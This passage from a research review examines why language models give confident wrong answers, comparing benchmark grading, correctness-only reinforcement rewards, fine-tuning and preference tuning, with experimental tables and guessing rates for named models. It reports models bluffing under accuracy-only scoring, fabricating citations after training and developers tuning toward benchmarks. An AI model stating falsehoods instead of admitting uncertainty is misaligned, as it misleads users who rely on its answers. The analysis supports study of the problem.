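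However, because the rule now said never to abstain, the researchers changed the check and prompted the model to pick the better of its two answers. The gain in accuracy came from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining. A method that kept abstaining when told to guess would still lose points, so stating the rule removes the conflict only for a method that can switch between guessing and abstaining.

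When the researchers told the models that each error would effectively lose them one point, their scores under that penalty rose even without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So these models guess partly by default, and an instruction can make them abstain more often.

But they did not abstain enough. With an effective penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at that penalty, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They also scored below zero at a penalty of 9. Stating the incentive therefore did not remove the overconfidence. The models may have misjudged their chances of being right, or the instruction may have weakened their habit of answering without eliminating it.

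### Objections to changing the scores

People rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect. Such tests need a penalty that suits the situation, because inventing a weight limit for a lift does more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym.

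Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose adding a calibration score to every benchmark result, alongside the existing accuracy score. They consider this compatible with penalties for errors. The calibration score would assess stated or internal probabilities, which such penalties affect only indirectly. But it can miss invented answers altogether. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error next to accuracy, and most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues looked.

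A more basic objection is that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, however models are scored. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, though they also list benchmark grading as one of four sources of hallucination. But OpenAI, in its own summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

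The disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define a "true" answer to input i that differs from model i's output. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. But an answer of "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination in this proof, because it differs from the defined answer. The theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also accept. It does not show that a model must state a falsehood when it could abstain, so it is no reason to keep grading abstentions as errors.

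### From an incentive to an effect

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students who bluff in exams, and describes them as always in "test-taking" mode. The comparison leaves out how benchmark scores come to influence a model. Students bluff because they want marks, but a language model has no stake in its scores, and running a benchmark does not change its weights. The scores can affect a model only if people use them to choose data, methods and versions, or if developers use similar scoring as a reward during training.

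Benchmarks could have made assistants guess only if developers chose between options by accuracy, those options differed in how often they guessed, and the choices favoured the ones that guessed more. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they present this as common practice and do not measure it. The Olmo 3 team, at least, chose checkpoints partly by benchmark scores.

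Indirect evidence also suggests that developers are under pressure to score well. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, it gave more weight to test questions that developers cannot see, "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Governments can add to the pressure. South Korea used the index in a competition for home-grown models, according to Seo (2026) in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Motif 3 had the highest index score of the entrants but lost in the overall assessment, amid a dispute over "benchmaxing", or tuning data and later training to raise benchmark scores instead of general ability.

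But pressure to score well need not make models guess more, because developers can also raise accuracy by adding knowledge, improving reasoning or training on questions that resemble the test. Mohsin and colleagues assert that binary grading leads to overconfidence through RLHF. However, RLHF trains a model on preference judgments rather than benchmark scores, so the link would need another step, such as developers choosing reward models by the accuracy of the assistants trained with them.

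Gemini 3 Pro is the most suggestive case. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of accuracy being used as SimpleQA's headline figure, which the test's creators did not intend. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 1% of the questions. The grading account predicts this behavior when a developer advertises accuracy on a test. But this is a single case, and Google may have trained the model to answer for other reasons, such as users' dislike of refusals.

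Developers also consider more than accuracy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which subtracts a point for every wrong answer. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Both companies therefore recognise that abstaining can be better than guessing, though neither document states how much this affects what the companies choose to release.

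### How often deployed models guess

If benchmark scores strongly favoured guessing at release, a developer would probably hesitate to replace a model that guesses with one that abstains. But OpenAI made roughly that change in 2025, when it released GPT-5-mini a few months after o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues compared the two models on SimpleQA, first with plain questions and then with an added instruction to make their best guess.

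| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain questions, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was more accurate when both were told to guess, so it had trailed because it abstained rather than because it knew less.

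GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points, while its right answers rose by 5.8 and its errors by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly one extra guess in eleven was right. A penalty of little more than a tenth of a point per error would have made those guesses lower its score overall. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so the extra guesses could only raise its score.

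The comparison supports the claim that scoring by accuracy can rank a model that guesses above an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. It counts against a strong version of the grading account, in which that ranking decides which models developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower SimpleQA accuracy, perhaps because its results on other tests mattered more.

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience. Besides an overall score, Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. This is g in the formula above. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for the other models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

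| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. "High" was the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, but one developer's "high" and another's "maximum" may involve very different amounts of reasoning, so the gap between 50% and 59% may not mean much. Differences in reasoning are unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 59%, however.

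The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, because it leaves out those the model got right. A model that knows more has fewer and probably harder questions left. A model with 65% accuracy and a guessing rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 21% of all questions, and so does a model with 40% accuracy and a guessing rate of 35%. A model can also get a very low rate by declining nearly every question it finds difficult. On a results page from when GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's leading model, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

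Even with these caveats, such differences must come partly from something that varies between developers. All of these companies pretrain on text in which people seldom admit ignorance, and their models appear on the same public leaderboards. If those conditions alone determined the guessing rate, OpenAI's and Google's models would guess about equally often. Possible causes include the demonstrations, the instructions to raters, the rewards and the scores that each company watches most closely, but the published rates don't show which of these matter.

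The rates can also change quickly within one company. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had added AA-Omniscience, which penalises guessing, to its main index in January 2026, so Google may have been responding to the new score. If so, the case would support the grading account, since penalising guesses would have reduced them. But the index changed only weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, and Google may have reduced guessing because of complaints about the earlier model or for other reasons.

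OpenAI's models were scored on the same index, but their guessing rate has not fallen to Google's level. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly and still ranked second overall, helped by strong results in science and factual knowledge. It was released more than a year after *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote. Knowing about the incentive was evidently not enough to bring the rate down to 4% or 11%. Only one of the index's nine tests penalised wrong answers, so a model that guessed often could still rank near the top.

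## What happens when training rewards only correct answers

A benchmark can encourage guessing only indirectly, when developers act on its scores. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the scoring rule is the training signal, and no human rates the answers. Researchers can also change the reward while keeping the model, questions and algorithm the same, so this kind of training is the most direct test of the grading account.

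Comparisons of released models are weaker evidence. Naboulsi (2026) found in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that open models fabricated citations far more often after assistant training than before it (56.7% against 4.8%). Training that rewards answers for looking well sourced could explain this, but so could ordinary instruction-following. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

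### How an update favours guessing

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Like the training of Olmo 3, GRPO makes a response more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below its group's average. Researchers call this difference the response's advantage.

Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". The table shows their advantages under a correctness-only reward and under one that also subtracts a point for each error.

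| Response | Correctness-only reward | Errors cost one point |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | +0.875 | +1.375 |
| Wrong (4) | −0.125 each | −0.625 each |
| "I don't know" (3) | −0.125 each | +0.375 each |

Under the correctness-only reward, the five answers have a combined advantage of +0.375 and the three abstentions have −0.375. The update therefore moves probability from abstaining to answering, even though four of the five answers were wrong. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the totals are −1.125 for the answers and +1.125 for the abstentions, so the update moves probability toward abstaining.

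The correctness-only update also makes the four wrong answers less likely, so the model may learn only the right answer to this question. But a new question has a different right answer, so mostly the tendency to answer carries over. If none of the eight responses is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the correctness-only reward can discourage abstention but never encourage it.

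*KARL* reports an experiment that closely matches this calculation. Its researchers used GRPO to train two assistants with different rewards on the same 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correctness-only reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
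| Llama 3.1 8B, errors cost one point | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness-only reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, errors cost one point | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

The correctness-only reward eliminated abstention in both models, but only Qwen made more errors as a result. Llama had rarely abstained to begin with, and its accuracy rose enough to reduce its errors.

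Ordinary SFT on the answers to the same questions also reduced abstention to zero in both models. Imitation and grading can therefore produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell which was responsible just from seeing that a finished assistant never abstains.

### Mathematics problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the habit of answering extends to questions that nobody could answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive integers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

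The researchers trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On solvable problems, a correct answer received a reward of 1, while errors and abstentions both received 0.

After training, abstention on unsolvable problems fell in all four models. The relative fall was more than 80% in some cases, though the starting rates were often low. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. This part of the study compares models before and after training, but doesn't compare them with models trained on a different reward, so it isolates the effect of the reward less well than the experiment in *KARL*.

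Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table shows how often the models abstained after training with and without these problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
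| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when unsolvable problems made up 30% of the training set. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five points or less, but by up to ten on one test of just 40 problems.

The models trained on unsolvable mathematics also abstained on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but all the answerable questions in their tests were about mathematics or physics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on the factual test, so the result does not show that the models could tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones.

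The remedy also left the reward for solvable problems unchanged, so a model that could not solve one still lost nothing by guessing. The training added problems with no solution, for which "I don't know" was the correct answer. But recognising that a problem has no solution is different from recognising that one does not know the solution.

### What the reward does to probabilities

Binary grading creates a direct incentive to inflate a model's probabilities when it is used as a training reward, but not when it is used to score a benchmark. During training, the model samples its answers, so its probabilities determine how often it earns the point.

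Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it samples them at those rates, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 60% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the likelier answer towards 1, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

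In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition problems, with its extended reasoning switched off, and calculated its confidence from token probabilities. Its average confidence on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Positive calibration error (PCE) measures overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems. Its last column shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

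| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.80 |
| Internal, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.75 |
| Stated, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.61 |
| Stated, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.53 |

Whether calibration worsened depends on the measure. PCE rose for internal confidence but fell for stated confidence, while ECE fell for both as accuracy improved. The PCE figures are also hard to interpret, because PCE exceeds ECE in the results even though the formula that Ma and colleagues give makes it a part of ECE. They may have averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over only the overconfident bins, in which case PCE could rise while fewer answers were overconfident.

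The last column shows more consistent evidence of harm. After training, both kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before, and stated confidence did so barely better than chance.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data from seven tasks, using SFT, GRPO with a correctness-only reward, or DPO. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

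| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.79 |

The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and GRPO did not worsen its ECE. The experiment shows that SFT repaired the calibration while the other two methods mostly failed to, but it does not show that reinforcement learning had damaged it.

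The DPO result also shows that preference tuning can leave a model overconfident even when its data contain no rater preference for assertive answers. The preferred responses were the SFT training labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or empty text. No human rater had compared the responses, yet the model remained poorly calibrated.

Xie and colleagues also report confidence and accuracy for each tenth of the answers, ranked by confidence. On TriviaQA, the starting model had a confidence of 1.00 in one tenth of its answers, but only 45% of them were right. After GRPO, the corresponding tenth was 44% right and had a confidence of 0.01, while the next tenth was 67% right and had a confidence of 0.96. This matches the two-answer calculation. A model that earns a point for judging its answer correctly scores best on average by replying "Yes" when the chance of being right is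 above 50% and "No" when it is below. The reward therefore pushes confidence toward 0 or 1, and here it replaced some overconfidence with underconfidence.

After SFT, in one tenth of the answers, 44% were right and the model's confidence was 0.46. The SFT loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, and the training data included both right and wrong answers from the model, labeled as such. Ordinary demonstrations contain no such labels, so this result does not conflict with the overconfidence that Leng and colleagues found in an SFT model.

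The training algorithm can also affect confidence, separately from the reward. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), models that predicted the probability of uncertain outcomes became overconfident with this division and were well calibrated without it. A later analysis in *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, shows that the division can also flatten probabilities or shift them between outcomes. Researchers who change the reward and the algorithm together could therefore mistake an effect of the division for an effect of the reward.

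### Paying for abstention

If rewarding only correct answers makes models guess, also rewarding abstention should make them guess less. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen amount r for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns more than abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2.

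| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The questions had four possible answers, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining was therefore never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, abstention increased from 0% to 41% in one model and to 100% in the other. These increases are far too large to be chance, even with only about 100 questions.

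A model can learn to abstain more often without learning which questions to abstain on. At the highest reward, 82% of the answers Qwen still gave were right, compared with 71% before training, so its abstentions were partly selective. Granite abstained on every question, including those it could answer.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that never penalises abstention. In this method, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, a second language model compares each response with web documents. The response earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a right answer.

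After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was almost unchanged (20.2% before training and 20.6% after), so the model had not lost the knowledge behind the answers it withheld. Chen and colleagues trained another copy with a language model's ratings of overall quality as the reward, and it still answered 68.8% of the questions wrongly, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the improvement.

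A model could earn the full reward by always abstaining, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. Ideally, such training nearly eliminates wrong answers, while right answers and abstentions keep their original ratio. If the starting model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, answers wrongly 50% and abstains 10%, the trained model would ideally answer correctly 80% of the time and abstain 20%. On a question the starting model never gets right, the trained model would always abstain. In practice, the model has to judge which kind of question it is facing. Chen and colleagues also found that when the penalty was too weak, the model avoided errors by giving short, uninformative responses.

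Rewarding abstention does not work if the model never abstains during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. Jha and colleagues used a reward of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for errors, but abstention stayed at zero. *KARL* first trained Llama with a correctness-only reward, then with one that also rewarded abstention when the model could not find the right answer. The model had stopped abstaining in the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce, and the model continued to answer everything.

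*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) explains why a penalty for errors cannot solve this problem. If every response in a group is an answer, increasing the penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally. Subtracting the group's average reward then cancels the change and leaves the advantages as they were.

Their own experiments with Qwen3-14B, which did abstain sometimes, had mixed results. Training with penalties for errors cut the share of TriviaQA questions it answered from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the variant. The error rate among its answers fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%. But under the test's scoring rule, only one of the four variants scored better than a model that always abstains, and only slightly. The penalties clearly made the model more cautious, but it improved much less at choosing which answers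 to withhold.

### A remedy does not identify the cause

Experiments in *KARL* and by Jha and colleagues show that the reward can cause guessing. When the experimenters changed only the reward, keeping the model and training questions fixed, the model's abstention rate moved in the predicted direction, in some cases from 0% to 100%. This is stronger causal evidence than the benchmark surveys, and it does not depend on what raters like.

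Rewarding only correct answers is enough to cause guessing, but this does not show that such a reward made earlier assistants overconfident. The chat models in which Zhou and colleagues found more boosters than hedges date from 2022 and 2023, before correctness-only rewards were common in assistant training. Tülu 3, an open assistant whose final training stage used one, came out in late 2024. Overconfidence can also arise without such a reward, since the SFT model that Leng and colleagues tested was already badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning.

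Rewarding only correct answers is a more plausible cause of overconfidence in recent assistants, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and usually trained them on one kind of question. Commercial developers combine many tasks and rewards, some of which may favour abstention. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, for example, abstentions on biographies rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

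The success of Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is weak evidence about why Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before the training. A reward that favoured abstention over errors could have changed that habit whether it came from raters, demonstrations, pretraining text or an earlier reward. Chen and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with a correctness-only reward, so their experiment does not test whether such a reward had caused the habit.

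Changing the demonstrations also works, as Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues found, so a remedy's success does not show that it corrected the original cause. A remedy can also fail even when it targets the cause. In *KARL*, the correctness-only reward had eliminated Llama's abstentions, and changing the reward afterwards did not bring them back.

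## At which stage of training confident errors appear

Overconfidence should appear or grow at a different stage of training under each of the four explanations: in the base model if it comes from pretraining text, after SFT if it comes from demonstrations, during preference tuning if it comes from raters, and during correctness-only reinforcement learning if it comes from grading. Researchers can test these predictions by asking successive checkpoints of one model the same questions.

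The stage at which confident errors appear depends on whether researchers measure tone or probability. Base models already state falsehoods without hedging, as GPT-2 XL did about the population of Mars, so this tone exists before any rater is involved. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and boosters in versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, but most other before-and-after evidence concerns probability.

### Base models are calibrated over words and meanings

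The best-known comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and took the probability of each letter from A to D as the model's confidence. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but assistant training made the match significantly worse. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams. OpenAI plotted results only from before and after assistant training, so the comparison cannot show whether SFT or RLHF caused the decline.

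Multiple-choice questions are also a special case, because each answer is a single letter. When a model answers in its own words, its probability is split between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

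More than 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they replied in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many of the assistant-trained versions were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the next-token loss. Suppose that a base model's largest group holds 70% of its answers but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

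The claim that pretraining finds all these adjustments is a conjecture. It requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among meanings. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the model cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models that reasoned before answering became miscalibrated on mathematics, but were underconfident rather than overconfident.

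SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so under the theory a model can remain calibrated after it. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning use different objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Taken alone, this result indicates that the change occurs during preference tuning, as the rater account predicts.

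### Confident errors rise at every stage of Tülu 3

Huang and colleagues found that the rise in confident errors starts earlier. They asked models 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, had them choose the most probable token at each step, and counted wrong answers with a geometric-mean token probability of at least 0.95. In one error, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a probability of 0.987. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the errors and confirmed 493.

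In five pairs of models, the assistant version made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as its base model. To find when in training the increase occurred, Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its published checkpoints. In the table, "confident" means a probability of at least 0.95, and the last column gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

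| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% of questions | 63 (0.3%) | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 258 (1.2%) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 (2.8%) | 12% |
| Correctness-only reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 852 (3.8%) | 13% |

Confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, but the model also became confident in about four times as many answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, and only the base model stayed within the 5% or so that calibration allows. That limit is approximate because the geometric mean of the token probabilities is higher than the full probability of a multi-token answer. The comparison between stages is still fair, since answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

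Training added 789 confident errors, of which 195 appeared at SFT, 363 at DPO and 231 at reinforcement learning. More than half therefore appeared at SFT and reinforcement learning, where no rater compares answers. Rater preference cannot be the only direct cause in this model family, though it could have had an indirect effect if preference-tuned models wrote some of the SFT demonstrations. The rise during reinforcement learning fits the increase in internal confidence that Ma and colleagues measured under the same kind of reward.

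These errors differ from the invented birthdays, where each attempt produced a new date. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that assistants had confidently answered wrong, about 68% of the errors persisted as the same wrong answer, so asking again would not have revealed any doubt about them.

### A misleading dip in the Mistral family

The Mistral checkpoints seem to support the rater account much better, since confident errors almost disappeared after SFT and returned after preference tuning. The base model made 186 such errors, the SFT version 13, and Zephyr, which was trained further with DPO, 655.

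Most of the dip comes from the length of the answers. The base model's answers were about three tokens long, while the SFT version wrote full sentences of 10 to 12 tokens. Suppose a ten-token sentence has six tokens with a probability of 0.99, including the name, and four ordinary words with a probability of 0.80 because another phrasing was possible. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.91, so the answer misses the 0.95 cutoff even though the model gave every token of the name a probability of 0.99. With a cutoff of 0.80, the SFT version made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

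The dip also disappears if the errors are measured as a share of all confident answers. The SFT version gave only about 93 answers above the original cutoff, and 14% of them were wrong, compared with 6% for the base model and 17% after DPO.

Huang and colleagues offer another check that does not depend on sentence length. They measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible first tokens. In Mistral, this entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But a model that answers in sentences often starts with a word such as "The", so its first token can become more predictable without any change in its confidence in the fact. The measure is more informative for Tülu 3, whose short answers usually start with the name asked for. In that model, entropy fell at every stage, from 3.63 to 2.82, 2.15 and 1.94.

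The calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues do not depend on sentence length either, and they show little harm from SFT in the same Mistral lineage. The disagreement with Tülu 3 may therefore be real. Differences in the demonstrations could explain it, since the Mistral version was trained on about 200,000 conversations and Tülu 3 on a mixture of 940,000 examples. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that SFT on instructions generally weakened calibration, and that the Alpaca examples did more harm than those from Open Assistant. Longer training made calibration worse in almost every comparison. These results are compatible with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, because demonstrations are not a representative sample of trivia questions.

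### How much the chat format contributes

An assistant normally receives a question inside a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from its own. Huang and colleagues removed this format to test whether it causes the confident errors.

| Model | Base model | Assistant with chat format | Assistant without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
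| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the format, the assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts make that doubtful, because removing the format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen and 85% in Llama.

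The test changed the prompt as well as the format. The base models were given an instruction to give only the name, followed by two worked examples, while the assistants in the last column were given only the question. The paper describes the two prompts as identical, but its appendix shows that they differ. The counts therefore don't show exactly how much of the increase comes from the format and how much from the weights. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense provide other evidence that the format matters. They report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

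### Why the direction is more reliable than the size

The tables in *The Alignment Paradox* also give inconsistent counts of confident errors. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38 in the main results, 63 in the stage comparison and 23 in the breakdown by question set. Tülu 3's final 852 errors are 22, 14 or 37 times as many, depending on which count is right. Differences in prompts could explain some of the discrepancy.

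The conflict over accuracy is more serious. In the main results, assistant training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 55.3% to 45.6%, but in the breakdown it raised accuracy from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. If accuracy fell, some of the new confident errors were on questions the base model had answered correctly, and lost knowledge or poorer recall partly explains them. If accuracy rose, the model made fewer errors but was more confident in them. Confident errors increased in every version of the figures, so the evidence that they increased is much stronger than the evidence for how much.

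These results don't measure tone, because the prompts asked for just a name, which left no room for a hedge. They also don't measure how often a model abstains. Becker and colleagues found that refusals in Olmo 3 rose after DPO and again after reinforcement learning, although both stages added confident errors in Tülu 3. The two families differ in many ways, but a model could plausibly abstain more often and still give higher probability to the errors it does make.

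### AI-labelled preferences and the rater explanation

The increase in confident errors at DPO looks like the best remaining evidence for the rater account, but its strength depends on who did the rating. Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset described in its title as "scaled AI feedback". Zephyr's jump from 13 to 655 confident errors is therefore not direct evidence about human preferences, though the AI judges may have picked up those preferences in their own training. Huang and colleagues do not report who labelled Tülu 3's preference pairs. If AI judges did, its rise from 258 to 621 is not direct evidence about human preferences either.

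One of their experiments compares AI and human labels by training Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after training on UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, and 1,718 after training on Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, where people chose the better answer. The count rose more with human labels, which is the direction the rater account predicts.

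However, the ranking reverses on ECE, which rose from 0.357 to 0.377 with the AI-labelled pairs but only to 0.362 with the human-labelled ones. The gap of 88 errors is only 0.4% of the questions, and the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. The experiment therefore gives little reason to blame human labels in particular.

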